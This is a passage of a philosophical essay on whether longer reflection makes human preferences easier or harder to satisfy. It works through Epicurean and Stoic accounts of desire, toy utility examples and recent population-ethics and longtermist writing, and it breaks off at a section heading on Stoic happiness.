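# Contentment through reflection in Epicurean, Stoic, Buddhist and Daoist thought

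## What is a satiable preference, and would reflection change it?

Epicureanism, Stoicism, Buddhism and Daoism all teach that people who reflect well come to want less. Epicurus (341–270 BCE) taught in Athens, in a garden that gave his school its name. A few of his letters survive, along with a set of short maxims called the *Principal Doctrines*. The Roman poet Lucretius set out the whole system in *On the Nature of Things* in the first century BCE. Zeno of Citium founded Stoicism, also in Athens, around 300 BCE. His books are lost, and most of what people now read as Stoicism comes from Seneca, Epictetus and Marcus Aurelius, who lived in the Roman Empire. Buddhism began in northern India around the fifth century BCE with the teaching of Siddhartha Gautama, the Buddha. Its fullest early collection of scriptures is the Pali canon, which monks passed on by memory before writing it down in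 Sri Lanka. The two Daoist classics, the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*, took shape in China, mostly in the fourth and third centuries BCE.

These schools disagree about the gods, the self and whether pleasure is worth pursuing, but each holds that a clear-headed person discovers how little is enough. However, people who knew more and thought for longer might instead find more things worth wanting, and might need far more resources to get them.

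### Wants that fill up and wants that don't

A preference is *satiable* if a modest amount of resources satisfies it almost fully. It is *insatiable* if more resources always matter, however much one already has. An insatiable preference is *linear* if each additional unit matters as much as the last.

Suppose that one unit is a year's grain for one household. Ruth wants her own family fed, so the first few units matter enormously to her, but the hundredth will probably go uneaten. Amos wants hungry households fed, wherever they are. If there are always more hungry households, the hundredth unit does as much to satisfy his preference as the first did.

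Ruth's satisfaction can be modelled simply as v(r) = r/(r+1), where r is the number of units she has. One unit gives 0.5, nine give 0.9 and ninety-nine give 0.99. Both farmers start with nothing and are offered a choice between nine units for certain and a coin toss for ninety-nine units or nothing. Ruth values the toss at 0.495, half of 0.99, and the nine units at 0.9, so she refuses the toss. She would refuse it even if the prize were all the grain on earth, because v never reaches 1 and the toss would still be worth less than 0.5 to her. Amos values the toss at 49.5 and the nine units at 9, so he accepts it.

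A preference can be insatiable without being linear. Somebody who values r units of grain at log₁₀(r+1), for example, gains less from each extra unit than from the one before, but the total value grows without limit. Nine units are worth 1 to them and ninety-nine are worth 2, so they are indifferent between nine units for certain and a fair coin toss for ninety-nine or nothing.

A ceiling on value does not make a preference satiable, either. If a billion replaces the 1 in Ruth's formula, v still never reaches 1, but she now needs nine billion units to get to 0.9, and over the first few million, each unit adds about as much value as the one before. This is why the definition includes the word "modest".

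### What people would want if they thought it through

An *idealized* preference is what a person would want after fuller information, clearer thought and longer reflection. Philosophers who think that a life goes well when it satisfies the person's preferences need a notion like this because actual preferences are often muddled. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Ahmed, who wants to catch the seven o'clock train and prefers to leave home at six because he wrongly thinks he has to. If he learned that he could leave at half past six, he would lose that preference. Clearer thought would also remove circular preferences, such as preferring ice cream to pie, pie to cake and cake to ice cream. Theorists disagree about whether idealizing may change a person's fundamental values, and the answer determines whether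 someone converted to Stoicism has idealized her preferences or replaced them.

Greaves and Lederman also separate *self-regarding* wants from the rest, since the wish that leads a person to give to charity does not seem to be about how her own life goes. A self-regarding want is about one's own life, pleasure, possessions or standing. An *other-regarding* want is about how things go for others or for the world. The border is blurry, since a parent's hopes for a child can be both. But the distinction matters in the case of Ruth and Amos, because Ruth could lose all interest in a tenth unit of grain for her own store and we still wouldn't know how much grain she would like strangers to have.

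### Why more thought might mean wanting more

People often respond to how vivid a problem is and hardly at all to how large it is. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought, notes evidence that people are often insensitive to scale when researchers ask what they would pay for charitable work. Somebody who would give the same sum to protect a thousand children as to protect a hundred thousand is more likely to have never taken in the second number than to have a satiable preference about children's lives. She would be unlikely to defend the pattern once a friend pointed it out, and correcting it would bring her closer to Amos.

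*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people compare populations of different size and happiness. Participants cared about both total and average welfare. They even preferred adding new suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, the preference for the population with the better total grew stronger. This is a shift towards the less satiable standard, because adding more happy people can always increase the total, while even a single village can have a high average. The study is only limited evidence, since a prompt in an experiment is very different from years of philosophical practice, and how participants ranked imaginary worlds tells us little about what they wanted for themselves.

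A wish for consistency might also change a satiable preference. If a flourishing town is worth having, a second one in a distant valley seems worth just as much, and it would be odd if its worth depended on how many other towns exist in places its inhabitants will never hear of. Anyone who applies this reasoning at every scale arrives at a linear preference. Forethought frames this as separability: on linear views, and only on those, each large enough parcel of resources contributes to the value of the world independently of the others.

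One can resist by insisting that value has an upper limit. But a limit on the value of the whole universe turns out to change little in practice. Suppose that someone accepts Ruth's formula for the amount of flourishing in existence, and then learns that the universe already holds a million units of it somewhere else. Nine more units now raise v by about nine trillionths, and ninety-nine more raise it by about ninety-nine trillionths. Any short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. So the person who turned down the coin toss when she counted from zero now accepts it, and her values haven't changed at all. She has learned a fact about the world. (The trick works only on people who care about the grand total. Ruth's want for her own family still starts from zero, whatever is going on in other galaxies.)

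Reflection might also put people off linear values. Forethought admits that such values can seem fanatical. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future, with human extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed world of a hundred billion free and happy people in one solar system. Many thoughtful people will take that as a reason to give up linearity.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find most of the alternatives demanding too, though some are demanding in a way that has nothing to do with satiation. If a view caps the value that humanity can add and counts goods and bads separately, a civilization spread over 10²² stars can miss half of the achievable value because one part in 10²² of it is bad. Extra resources do nothing to meet this demand for purity. They call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly as good as the best, and conclude that there is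 little reason to think people's moral views would become more easygoing even after much more reflection. This conclusion does not cover selfish wants, and it is weaker than a prediction that moral views would become *less* easygoing.

Reflection may also widen people's concern beyond the family and friends most of them now favour. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the same two authors, gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. This person suspects that, after countless years of earnest ethical reflection, they would see no rational ground for giving their partner's interests special weight and would spend the money elsewhere. A modest sum keeps one partner happy, but doing the same for eight billion strangers would take roughly eight billion times as much. If the person also comes to think it good for more happy people to exist, their preference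 has no natural limit. However, the paper suggests that many people would see their more reflective selves as alien and ignore the advice.

Finally, reflection could reveal things to want that nobody has thought of. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. Forethought quotes both men and doubts that either meant it literally, but points out that their brains were very similar, so nobody knows what other kinds of mind could feel. In one survey the essay cites, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

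A preference with a higher ceiling can still be satiable, though. The best experience might require few resources. The essay mentions the possibility of a brief bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube, and a person who wanted an hour of that would need almost nothing. Her preference becomes insatiable only if she wants the experience again and again, or for more and more people.

### Do selfish wants run out?

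Most of these considerations concern what people want for others. What people want for their own lives looks much easier to satisfy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume that most actors get fairly rapidly diminishing returns from wealth, and find it plausible that the same is true of power. They suggest that most people would much rather have certain power over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Someone with a linear preference for power would value the two offers equally. Under Ruth's formula, the first is worth 0.5 and the second about 0.09. The example is a good one, though it rests on common sense rather than a survey.

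Forethought likewise holds that self-interested preferences typically show rapidly diminishing returns, while altruistic ones diminish more slowly and can be linear. Someone who gets very rich could therefore give nearly all of their wealth to strangers while caring about them only slightly. Suppose that each unit Ruth gives to strangers is worth 0.001 to her. She keeps thirty-one units for her family. The thirty-second would add less than 0.001 to v, so she gives it to strangers, along with every unit after it, whether she owns fifty units or fifty million.

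The weak point is the assumption that selfish preferences are satiable. Forethought sees nothing incoherent in a selfish preference that is linear in resources. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. Another might collect galaxies the way people collect stamps, or want ever more shrines to himself. The most familiar case is the desire to rank above others. If two rivals each want more galaxy-sized art installations than the other has, no quantity of resources can satisfy both.

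The same essay considers billionaires, whose combined wealth of around $16 trillion would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return without touching the principal. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not greatly raise the share that people spend on others. It does show that great wealth alone does not make people act as though they have enough, but it is even weaker evidence about idealized preferences, since nobody supposes that billionaires have thought more carefully than other people about what they want.

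Longer reflection might quiet the selfish wants that money doesn't satisfy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this idea in 2024. On this view, the selfish and partial side of human values might disappear on reflection, or "saturate", so that more impartial values would dominate in practice. Carlsmith objects that this is a substantive and convenient empirical hypothesis, of a kind that people put forward without defending. His objection is much weaker than a claim that selfish wants would keep growing.

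The Epicurean, Stoic, Buddhist and Daoist schools each give reasons why desire for wealth, pleasure or standing should fade in a person who understands it, and each teaches exercises meant to make it fade. People have tried these methods over many centuries.

### What would count as counterevidence

The view being tested is that people's preferences would become harder to satisfy if they thought longer and knew more. A single person who thinks hard, learns a great deal and ends up content with little refutes the claim that preferences always become harder to satisfy, but it would take many suitable examples to cast doubt on the claim that they tend to.

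The contentment must come from reflection. Someone who stops wanting what she can't have may simply have an *adaptive* preference, one that has shrunk to fit her circumstances without her choosing that change. A contented emperor is therefore better evidence than a contented prisoner. The desire must also have subsided. A monk who lies awake thinking about food and doesn't eat has shown admirable willpower, but he still wants the food. To count as satisfied, he must not care about having more, even if he could have it without sacrifice or breaking a rule.

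The reasons must also hold up under better information. A disciple who stays calm only because she accepts a false account of nature or of what follows death might not be calm if she were fully informed. The result also must not be true by definition. Greaves and Lederman exclude from "rationality" any requirement that rests on a prior claim about which lives are better, and the same caution applies here. If a school calls people wise only after they have stopped wanting riches, it has not shown that wisdom made them stop.

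A treatise records what a teacher expected reflection to do. That expectation deserves some weight, because it may rest on decades of watching pupils, but evidence of what happened to the pupils deserves more.

The last condition is scope, meaning whose welfare the preference covers. Suppose Ruth studies with one of these schools and becomes content with two units of grain instead of nine. The same studies might also persuade her that every hungry household matters as much as her own, or that she must work to free all beings from suffering, as in the bodhisattva vow of Mahayana Buddhism. She would then be much harder to satisfy, even though she wants less for herself.

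## Why does Epicurus say that desire has a limit?

Epicurus held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. He concluded that someone with plain food, water, shelter and a few reliable friends can have as much pleasure as anyone, even though people can usually imagine more pleasure than they have. He based this on a classification of desires and an unusual account of what pleasure is.

### Bread, lobster and statues

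In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus divides desires into natural and empty ones. An *empty desire* rests on a false opinion and has no natural limit. Some natural desires are also necessary, either for happiness, for the body's ease, or for life itself.

In the *Principal Doctrines*, Epicurus says that a desire is unnecessary if leaving it unfulfilled causes no pain. The desire for food is therefore necessary, because a person who doesn't eat suffers and then dies. The desire for a cloak in winter is necessary for the body's ease. Epicurus gives no example of a desire that is necessary for happiness alone. O'Keefe (2021) points out in *The Normativity of Nature in Epicurean Ethics and Politics* that friendship would fit, although the Epicureans never list it.

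Fine food is harder to classify. O'Keefe discusses an example from the classicist Julia Annas, the desire for lobster. Human beings want food by nature, but nobody needs lobster. A woman who wants lobster, finds none at the market and cheerfully eats lentils has a natural but unnecessary desire. If she comes to believe that she needs lobster, and the lentils make her miserable, her desire has become empty. Only her opinion of lobster has changed. Epicurus says one sign of an empty desire is that people strain hard for something whose absence wouldn't hurt them.

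The desire for fame is usually empty. An ancient commentator on the *Doctrines*, whose notes Anderson (2004) reproduces, lists kingship and statues in one's own honour as neither natural nor necessary. But Epicurus also says that people first sought renown because they thought it would make them safe from others, and that if it does, they have gained something naturally good. A man might reasonably want to be well enough known that nobody dares to rob him. Fame beyond that won't make him any safer, and if he wants to be more famous than his neighbour, he will need more whenever the neighbour catches up.

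### From pleasure to natural wealth

The argument for a limit begins with the claim that pleasure is the good. The Epicureans supported this claim by pointing to newborn animals, which seek pleasure and avoid pain before they are taught anything. On O'Keefe's reading, they used infants as evidence of what is good, not as models for adults to follow. Because the Epicureans denied that nature has purposes, they had to work out what is good from what people in fact seek for its own sake, and infants give clear evidence of this because they have no opinions to confuse the matter.

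Unusually, Epicurus counts freedom from pain as a pleasure. Diogenes Laertius reports in his *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of philosophers' lives, that Epicurus recognised both pleasures of motion and pleasures of rest, which scholars call kinetic and static. Drinking when thirsty is a kinetic pleasure, and no longer being thirsty is a static one. The static pleasure of the mind is *ataraxia*, freedom from mental disturbance. Together with freedom from bodily pain, it is the Epicurean goal of life.

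Epicurus says in the third Principal Doctrine that pleasure is greatest when all pain has gone. In the eighteenth, he adds that once the pain of want has gone, bodily pleasure can vary but can't grow. For example, wine gives a different pleasure from water, but not a greater one. We reach the limit of mental pleasure by thinking through whatever used to frighten us.

It takes little to remove the pain of want. Epicurus tells Menoeceus that bread and water give the highest pleasure to someone who is hungry and thirsty, and that whatever is natural is easy to get. In the fifteenth Doctrine, he concludes that the wealth nature requires is limited and easy to acquire, while the wealth people seek because of empty opinion has no limit.

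This limit is stricter than Ruth's. Under her formula, r/(r+1), even the hundredth unit of grain adds a little satisfaction. Suppose instead that an Epicurean needs two units to keep his household free from hunger. His satisfaction reaches its maximum of 1 at two units and stays there. Both are offered a choice between two units for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of ninety-nine units and a 1% chance of nothing. Ruth gambles, because her expected satisfaction is 0.98 with the gamble and 0.67 without it. The Epicurean refuses, because the gamble would lower his expected satisfaction from 1 to 0.99, and he would refuse even a much larger prize at the same odds.

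Most people are not at this maximum. Diogenes Laertius reports that the Epicureans distinguished the happiness of the gods, which is the highest and cannot increase, from another kind, in which pleasures can be added and taken away. Someone who still has pains and fears can become happier. In the letter, Epicurus promises that a student who practises its precepts will live like a god among people.

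### Why a longer life would add nothing

A person can be hard to satisfy even if there is a limit on how pleasant any one day can be. If each painless day is worth 1 and the days add up, ten thousand days are worth 10,000, so the person's preference for such days is linear, even though each day requires only a loaf of bread. Forethought imagines a person who reasons this way and wants ever more years of bliss.

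Epicurus says in the nineteenth Doctrine that an endless life would hold no more pleasure than a limited one, and that anyone who works out where pleasure stops can see this. The body behaves as if pleasure had no limit and only infinite time could supply it. But the mind can work out what the body needs and lose its fear of eternity, and then it no longer needs infinite time. It still doesn't shun pleasure, and when death comes it doesn't feel that it has missed any part of the best life.

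Rosenbaum (1990), in *Epicurus on Pleasure and the Complete Life*, defends this claim by comparing static pleasure to complete health. A person either is completely healthy or isn't. Someone who has been completely healthy for forty years is no healthier than someone who has been so for twenty, so if complete health were the highest good, both would have all of it.

The Roman statesman Cicero objected that a longer pain is worse, so a longer pleasure should be better. He added that if duration didn't matter, Jupiter would be no happier than Epicurus. Epicurus would probably have accepted that conclusion. To the argument about pain, Rosenbaum replies that thirst grows until one drinks, but once quenched, it doesn't become more quenched over time.

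The classicist David Furley made a better objection. It may be senseless to want greater health than complete health, but it is not irrational to want complete health for longer. Rosenbaum grants this, but answers that a desire can have no reason behind it without being irrational, and that the wish for more years of perfect pleasure may be such a desire. He says that most people would choose fifty such years over twenty-five, but that this shows only what they prefer, not what is preferable.

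This defends Epicurus's theory of value but somewhat weakens his theory of desire. An idealized preference needs no further reason behind it. If a fully informed Epicurean would still choose fifty years over twenty-five, and a thousand over fifty, then her preference for life is insatiable, even though philosophers can find no ground for it. Rosenbaum suggests that the desire is arguably empty because it rests on the false belief that happiness requires a long life. But a person could drop that belief and still like the idea of living another century.

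Mitsis (1988), in *Pleasure, Happiness, and Desire*, considers a milder reading, in which Epicurus meant equal *levels* of pleasure, so that no day in an infinite life would be more pleasant than the best day in a finite one. This is much easier to believe, and it leaves people free to want more days. Mitsis rejects it because people would then lose something good by dying and have a reason to fear death, which Epicurus can't allow. Epicurus needs the stronger claim to make people easy to satisfy, though it is the hardest of his claims to accept.

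Lucretius offered some independent support for this view by arguing that nobody minds having missed the ages before they were born, so it seems odd to mind missing the ages after death. A critic can reply that people make plans for the future and none for the past. Gisela Striker, another critic, compared a life to an opera. People who came for the whole opera aren't consoled to hear that the first act was perfect. Rosenbaum answers that nobody can say what the acts of a life are, since a career can always go better and there are always more great-grandchildren to meet. On his reading, Epicurus thinks a life is complete whenever a person is wholly engaged in what she is doing, without anxiety about finishing it. This answers Striker's worry about unfinished lives, but it gives an engaged person no reason to stop wanting more time.

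### How false beliefs keep desire going

Epicurus thought that most people were afraid, and that fear made them too greedy to reach the limit of desire by accident. Lucretius says that fear of death drives people to pile up money and fight for office, because poverty and obscurity feel to them like standing at death's door. Someone who wants money as a defence against death will never have enough, because no amount can protect them from it.

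Epicurus answers the fear of death by arguing that good and bad require awareness, which ends at death. We never exist at the same time as our death. He says that understanding this makes a mortal life enjoyable, without lengthening it, by removing the yearning for immortality. He also argues that the gods need no appeasing, because they are perfectly happy and so feel no anger and have no reason to make trouble for anyone.

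This is why he thought contentment required physics. In the twelfth Doctrine he says that nobody who half believes the myths can lose their fears without studying nature. Luxury fails as a remedy because it leaves the fears where they were. If the pleasures of debauched people did rid them of their fears and teach them the limits of desire, he says, we would have nothing to blame them for. (Cicero was appalled. He said one might as well excuse parricides, provided that they weren't greedy.)

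Later knowledge has mostly supported this part of the theory. Few people now see an eclipse as a threat, and the argument about death does not depend on Epicurus's outdated physics, only on the premise that awareness ends when the body breaks up. The argument cannot help people who reject that premise, and it removes only the fear of being dead, so a parent can accept it fully and still worry about leaving small children behind.

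Removing a false belief removes a desire only if the desire depended on it. O'Keefe takes this to be the practical use of the word "natural". Nobody has to learn to want sex, so argument can't abolish the desire and a person can only manage it. But people learn to want a statue, so they can examine the opinion that desire depends on. One Epicurean exercise was to ask of each desire what would happen if it were fulfilled and if it weren't.

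The Epicureans knew that people can accept an argument and still hold the belief it refutes. Lucretius describes a man who says that he will feel nothing after death but is horrified at the thought of wild animals tearing his corpse. O'Keefe (2020), in *Epicurean Advice for the Modern Consumer*, describes the later Epicurean Philodemus's reply to people who accepted the general argument about death but still dreaded dying at sea. He pointed out that one can just as well drown in a bath, and that being eaten by fish is no worse than being eaten by maggots. Such cases suggest that accepting a theory achieves little on its own, and that reflection has to be long and specific to change what people want.

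### Readiness for little

Epicurus was not an ascetic, though he is often taken for one. In his letter to Menoeceus, he says that he values independence from outward things so as to be content with little when there isn't much, and "not so as in all cases to use little". He thought that the people who least need luxury enjoy it most, and that a habit of plain eating puts a person in a better condition for the occasional feast and makes them unafraid of bad luck.

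Epicurus's own conduct fits this. O'Keefe recounts that he asked a friend for a small pot of cheese so he could have a feast, and that he drank unmixed wine just before he died. His follower Metrodorus criticised the Cynics, who lived in deliberate poverty to avoid the trouble of earning money. Metrodorus thought that with wealth, as with health, a little trouble now prevents worse trouble later.

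Scholars disagree about how relaxed Epicurus was about luxury. On permissive readings, a wise person may happily take whatever luxuries come along. Mitsis is more suspicious, because someone who grows attached to white bread and learns to despise brown risks forgetting that the most complete pleasure consists in not being hungry. O'Keefe imagines getting used to good Thai food and then accepting the only job on offer, in rural Minnesota, over an hour's drive from the nearest decent Thai restaurant. Epicurus would blame the attachment to Thai food rather than Minnesota. Such cases count against careless indulgence, but not against enjoying a luxury such as cheese.

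If Epicurus recommends being ready to live on little, his ideal student comes close to having a fully satiable preference. She gladly eats a feast when someone serves it, doesn't miss it the next day, and doesn't lie awake resisting the thought of food. Whether she has lost interest in more or has only learned to live without it depends on whether Epicurus is right that more would not be better.

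### Is freedom from pain a pleasure at all?

The Cyrenaics, hedonists who followed Socrates's associate Aristippus, thought Epicurus had misdescribed pleasure. They recognised only pleasure in motion and compared the painless state he described to being asleep.

Cicero took up the complaint in Book II of his dialogue *De Finibus* (*On Ends*), where he argues with Torquatus, who speaks for the Epicureans. Cicero says that everybody knows three conditions: pleasure, pain and the absence of both. He asks whether a man who mixes a drink, but isn't thirsty himself, feels the same pleasure as the thirsty man who drinks it. Torquatus loses his temper and complains that Cicero is quibbling. He could have answered that the man mixing the drink is better off, since he already has what the drinker is still trying to get.

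Cicero's point about infants is a stronger objection. A baby reaches for sweet tastes and warm skin, which are kinetic pleasures. Feeling no pain doesn't move it to do anything. So the evidence that pleasure is the good concerns kinetic pleasure, while the limit applies to the absence of pain. Rosenbaum himself allows that kinetic pleasure seems able to grow indefinitely, and that someone who took it to be the highest good would naturally want to live longer to have more of it. If the Cyrenaics are right about what pleasure is, the argument for a limit fails.

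The Epicureans' best reply is that people stop wanting when their pain stops. Epicurus says that people feel a need for pleasure only when its absence pains them. Earlier in the dialogue, Cicero has Torquatus discuss an argument by the Stoic Chrysippus that pleasure isn't a good. Chrysippus argues that a hand in its ordinary state wants nothing, but would want pleasure if pleasure were a good. Torquatus thinks this refutes the Cyrenaics but not Epicurus, because on Epicurus's view the hand wants nothing because it is free from pain and so already has the greatest pleasure.

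This may be true of hands, but people who have eaten enough still order dessert. An Epicurean can say that dessert varies their pleasure without increasing it, or that they order it because of a false opinion. Neither answer shows that a well-informed person would be indifferent to variety.

Mitsis thinks that by pleasure Epicurus meant not a feeling but something closer to the satisfaction of natural needs. A need is either satisfied or not, so there is no neutral state, and a need that is already satisfied can't be satisfied further. Mitsis uses this reading to defend Epicurus against critics who treat him as if he were Bentham, trying to maximise a sensation that varies in strength and length. Mitsis himself raises a problem for this reading. If guards force-feed a prisoner on hunger strike, they meet his need for food, yet it would be strange to say that he is enjoying himself, so pleasure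 must depend partly on the prisoner's own attitude.

Mitsis's reading makes Epicurus consistent, but it also makes the limit almost a matter of definition. If "pleasure" means having one's needs met, then no more pleasure is possible once they are met. People who understood this might still want the delights that Cicero calls pleasure. Epicurus expected that they wouldn't, but his definition can't establish this because it is a claim about human psychology.

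### How much is enough?

Arthur Schopenhauer admired Epicurus's classification of desires, but in *The Wisdom of Life* (1851) he doubted that anybody could say where a reasonable desire for possessions should stop. He argued that contentment depends on the relation between what a man has and what he expects to have. He compared measuring it by possessions alone to writing a fraction without a denominator. One man doesn't miss things he has never thought of claiming, while another with a hundred times as much is wretched because he can't get the one thing he wants.

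Epicurus could agree with all of this and recommend reducing the denominator. He is said to have advised that the way to make a person rich is to reduce their desires, not to give them money. The disagreement is about whether expectations have a natural limit. For food they seem to, since a stomach holds only so much. It is less clear how many rooms a house needs before its owner stops wanting another, and Epicurus needs his theory of empty opinion to answer that.

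Security raises a similar difficulty, because peace of mind includes confidence about the future. O'Keefe asks why, if $10,000 in savings lets a person stop worrying about next year's food and rent, $1,000,000 wouldn't be better. Epicureans answer that great wealth is hard to get without serving a mob or a ruler, and that a wise person who came into a fortune by luck would share it to win the neighbours' goodwill, because friends provide better security than money. Philodemus adds that people who devote themselves to managing property come to love money and agonise over every loss.

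These warnings about the burdens of wealth are sensible, but they don't show that a fortune would be worthless to someone who could get it without sacrifice and then forget about it. A larger reserve always protects against some further disaster, even if only a very unlikely one. So the Epicurean's flat line should probably be something like Ruth's curve, where each addition to the store is worth less than the last but never quite worthless. That would still be a satiable preference. Epicurus would have to give up the claim that more adds nothing, but he could still say that a modest amount is nearly as good as any.

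### Which desires are natural?

The limit depends on which desires are natural, and ancient reports conflict on this. According to one, the desire for sex is natural but unnecessary, and desires for a particular kind of food, clothing or sex are empty. Annas dismisses this report, partly because she thinks people need sex as much as clothing. O'Keefe replies that the Epicureans plainly disagreed with her, since they classed sex with meat and exotic wine as things nobody suffers from lacking. He suggests that the report's claim about particular kinds covers only people who believe they *must* have them, which would bring it close to Annas's own treatment of lobster.

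In *A Functional Reading of the Epicurean Classification of Desires*, Robitzsch (2021) argues that the practical significance of the scheme is clear, but which desires belong in each class is not. He suggests that the Epicureans may have allowed for some variation in human nature. This makes the scheme more believable, since an invalid and a ploughman do need different things. But it also weakens the conclusion that everyone's natural wants are small, because some people may by nature need a good deal.

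Curiosity is the hardest case for Epicurus's claim that desire has a limit. He says in the eleventh Doctrine that if fears about the heavens and death didn't trouble us, and if we knew the limits of pain and desire, we would have no need to study nature. He treats inquiry as a medicine, which a healthy person doesn't need. Cicero thought that nature gave human beings a desire for truth, which shows most clearly when their minds are at ease and they grow eager to learn even how the stars move. Rosenbaum suggests that Epicurus's necessary desires include intellectual ones, which may differ from person to person. If so, some people will go on wanting to know more after every pain and fear has gone, and the argument about hunger and thirst doesn't establish where they should stop.

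## Why do the Stoics say that wealth adds nothing to happiness?

The Stoics thought that happiness requires no wealth, whereas Epicurus thought that it requires a little, because hunger is painful. On the Stoic view, a wise person is as happy under torture as at dinner, and a fortune would not make them happier in either case. But the Stoics also thought it reasonable to prefer the dinner, and Seneca said that a wise person could own any amount of money if it was honestly earned. Someone who became a Stoic might therefore care much less about money without ending up with less of it.

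In *On Ends*, Cicero has Marcus Cato, a Roman senator famous for his strict principles, present the Stoic case. Cato begins with infants, as the Epicureans do. He says they want what keeps them healthy before they have felt any pleasure, so they can't be seeking pleasure. He adds that children enjoy working things out for themselves even when they gain nothing by it. The Stoics thought knowledge worth having for its own sake, whereas Epicurus had valued inquiry because it relieves fear.

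### Desire as a judgment

The Stoics held that every adult desire depends on a judgment. Shogry's *Psychological Disease and Action-Guiding Impressions in Early Stoicism* sets out the steps. A person first has an impression, a thought that she hasn't yet accepted or rejected. Some impressions present an action, such as drinking this glass of wine, as the fitting thing to do. If she assents, meaning that she accepts the thought as true, she forms an impulse to drink. If she doesn't assent, she forms no impulse and doesn't reach for the glass.

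The Stoics called an impulse a passion, and considered it a disorder, when it came from wrongly judging something to be good or bad. Appetite is the passion for a supposed good that lies ahead, and pleasure is the passion for one that has arrived. Fear and distress are the corresponding passions for future and present supposed evils.

Suppose Clara has worked in a shipping office for six years and hopes to become its manager. It seems to her that the post would be good and that she ought to long for it. When she assents to this, she has an appetite for the post. She also accepts that being passed over would be bad, so she fears it. Then a colleague gets the job. It seems to Clara that something bad has happened to her and that misery is the fitting response. When she assents to this too, she is miserable.

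A Stoic teacher would ask Clara to re-examine what she accepted. Her colleague did get the job, but according to the Stoics nothing bad has happened to Clara, because she is as honest and sensible as she was yesterday. Once she really stops believing that something bad has happened to her, her distress ends. If she also stops believing that the post was a good, her longing for it ends too. She can still think a manager's salary is worth having if it comes, and apply for the next vacancy.

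Clara doesn't need willpower now, because she has no desire left to resist. Plato and Aristotle thought that some desires arise independently of reason, so someone who knows better may still have to resist an appetite. The early Stoics denied that an adult's mind has any non-rational part. They went further than Epicurus, who thought that argument could remove the desire for a statue but not the desire for sex.

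The Stoic view is also harder to believe. A man can sincerely tell his doctor that whisky is ruining him and still want a drink on the way home. The Stoics explain this by saying that his old opinion has hardened. Epictetus, a former slave whose pupil recorded his teaching in the *Discourses*, says that a person who notices that he wants money and reasons about it at once gets over the desire. If he does nothing, the next sight of money arouses his desire more quickly, and eventually his love of money hardens.

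Shogry argues that a hardened opinion changes impressions as well as assent. A trained musician hears that a melody is in the Dorian mode, where a beginner hears only that it is sad. Similarly, someone who loves wine and is offered Merlot at breakfast sees something to drink. Someone who loves money doesn't see it that way, though he may see a chance to avoid tipping the waiter. On this reading, an argument against greed has to change how money looks to a person, which will take more than hearing the argument once. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because whenever someone understands the argument and still wants the money, a Stoic can say that the old opinion hasn't gone.

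### Is virtue the only good?

Clara's cure also depends on the promotion not really being a good. Cato argues that only what is morally honourable is good, because whatever is good is praiseworthy and whatever is praiseworthy is honourable. People usually reply that many good things deserve no praise. Cato answers that what is good is desirable, what is desirable is pleasing, and people esteem what pleases them, so they approve of it and praise it. But a hot bath after a cold walk is desirable and pleasing, and nobody praises it the way they praise honesty.

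Cato also argues that pain can't be an evil, because brave people despise it and nobody can despise something he believes to be an evil. However, a firefighter may think burns are very bad and still go into a burning house, because leaving a child there would be worse. Cicero, who answers Cato in Book IV, doubts that such brief arguments ever changed anybody's opinion. He says philosophy should correct our lives and wishes rather than the words we use.

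The Stoics had a better argument, which William Stephens reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Ethics*. They argued that a real good must be beneficial in itself, and that wealth and health aren't, because people can use them well or badly. One heir might use a fortune to build a hospital, while another uses it to drink himself to death. This shows that wealth isn't good for everyone regardless of how they use it, but the heir who builds the hospital may still be better off for being rich. Aristotle's followers, the Peripatetics, took the middle position that virtue matters most and that health and property are lesser goods.

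Cato's account of how people grow up comes closest to a claim about idealized preferences. Children are attached to food, safety and their own bodies. As their reason develops, they begin to choose such things consistently, and eventually they value the consistency far more than the things. Cato compares this to coming to like a new friend more than the person who made the introduction. This believably explains how a person might come to care more about acting well than about being rich. But people who make a new friend seldom stop caring about the old one, and the Stoics need to show that wealth adds nothing to happiness.

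### Preferred indifferents and the archer

Aristo, an early Stoic, concluded that nothing except virtue and vice makes any difference. Cato objects that wisdom would then have no function, since there would be nothing to choose between. Zeno, the school's founder, used the word "promoted" for things that are worth choosing but not good. He pointed out that at a royal court people speak of officials as promoted to honour, but never of the king. In this comparison, virtue is the king, and health and wealth are the officials. English-speaking scholars call such things *preferred indifferents*, meaning that they are reasonable to choose but add nothing to happiness. Poverty and illness are dispreferred. Other things are neither preferred nor dispreferred, such as whether the number of hairs on one's head is odd or even.

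Cato uses the example of an archer to explain why it can make sense to pursue something that adds nothing to happiness. The archer does everything he can to hit a target, but his ultimate aim is to do everything he can to shoot straight. Hitting the target is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". If a gust of wind carries the arrow away, he has still achieved his aim. Clara can likewise prepare carefully for her interview and count herself successful before she hears the result. Stephens says the wise person wishes with reservation. She wishes to see her friend if it is fated, so she isn't disappointed when the friend doesn't come.

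But if it doesn't matter where the arrow lands, it's unclear why anyone should aim carefully. Cato replies that wisdom is more like dancing or acting than medicine or navigation, because the point of a dance is to dance it well. This answer works for archery as a sport, but it is less convincing for a nurse who does everything correctly and whose patient still dies, since the patient's recovery seems to be why the nursing mattered.

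### Happiness that cannot grow

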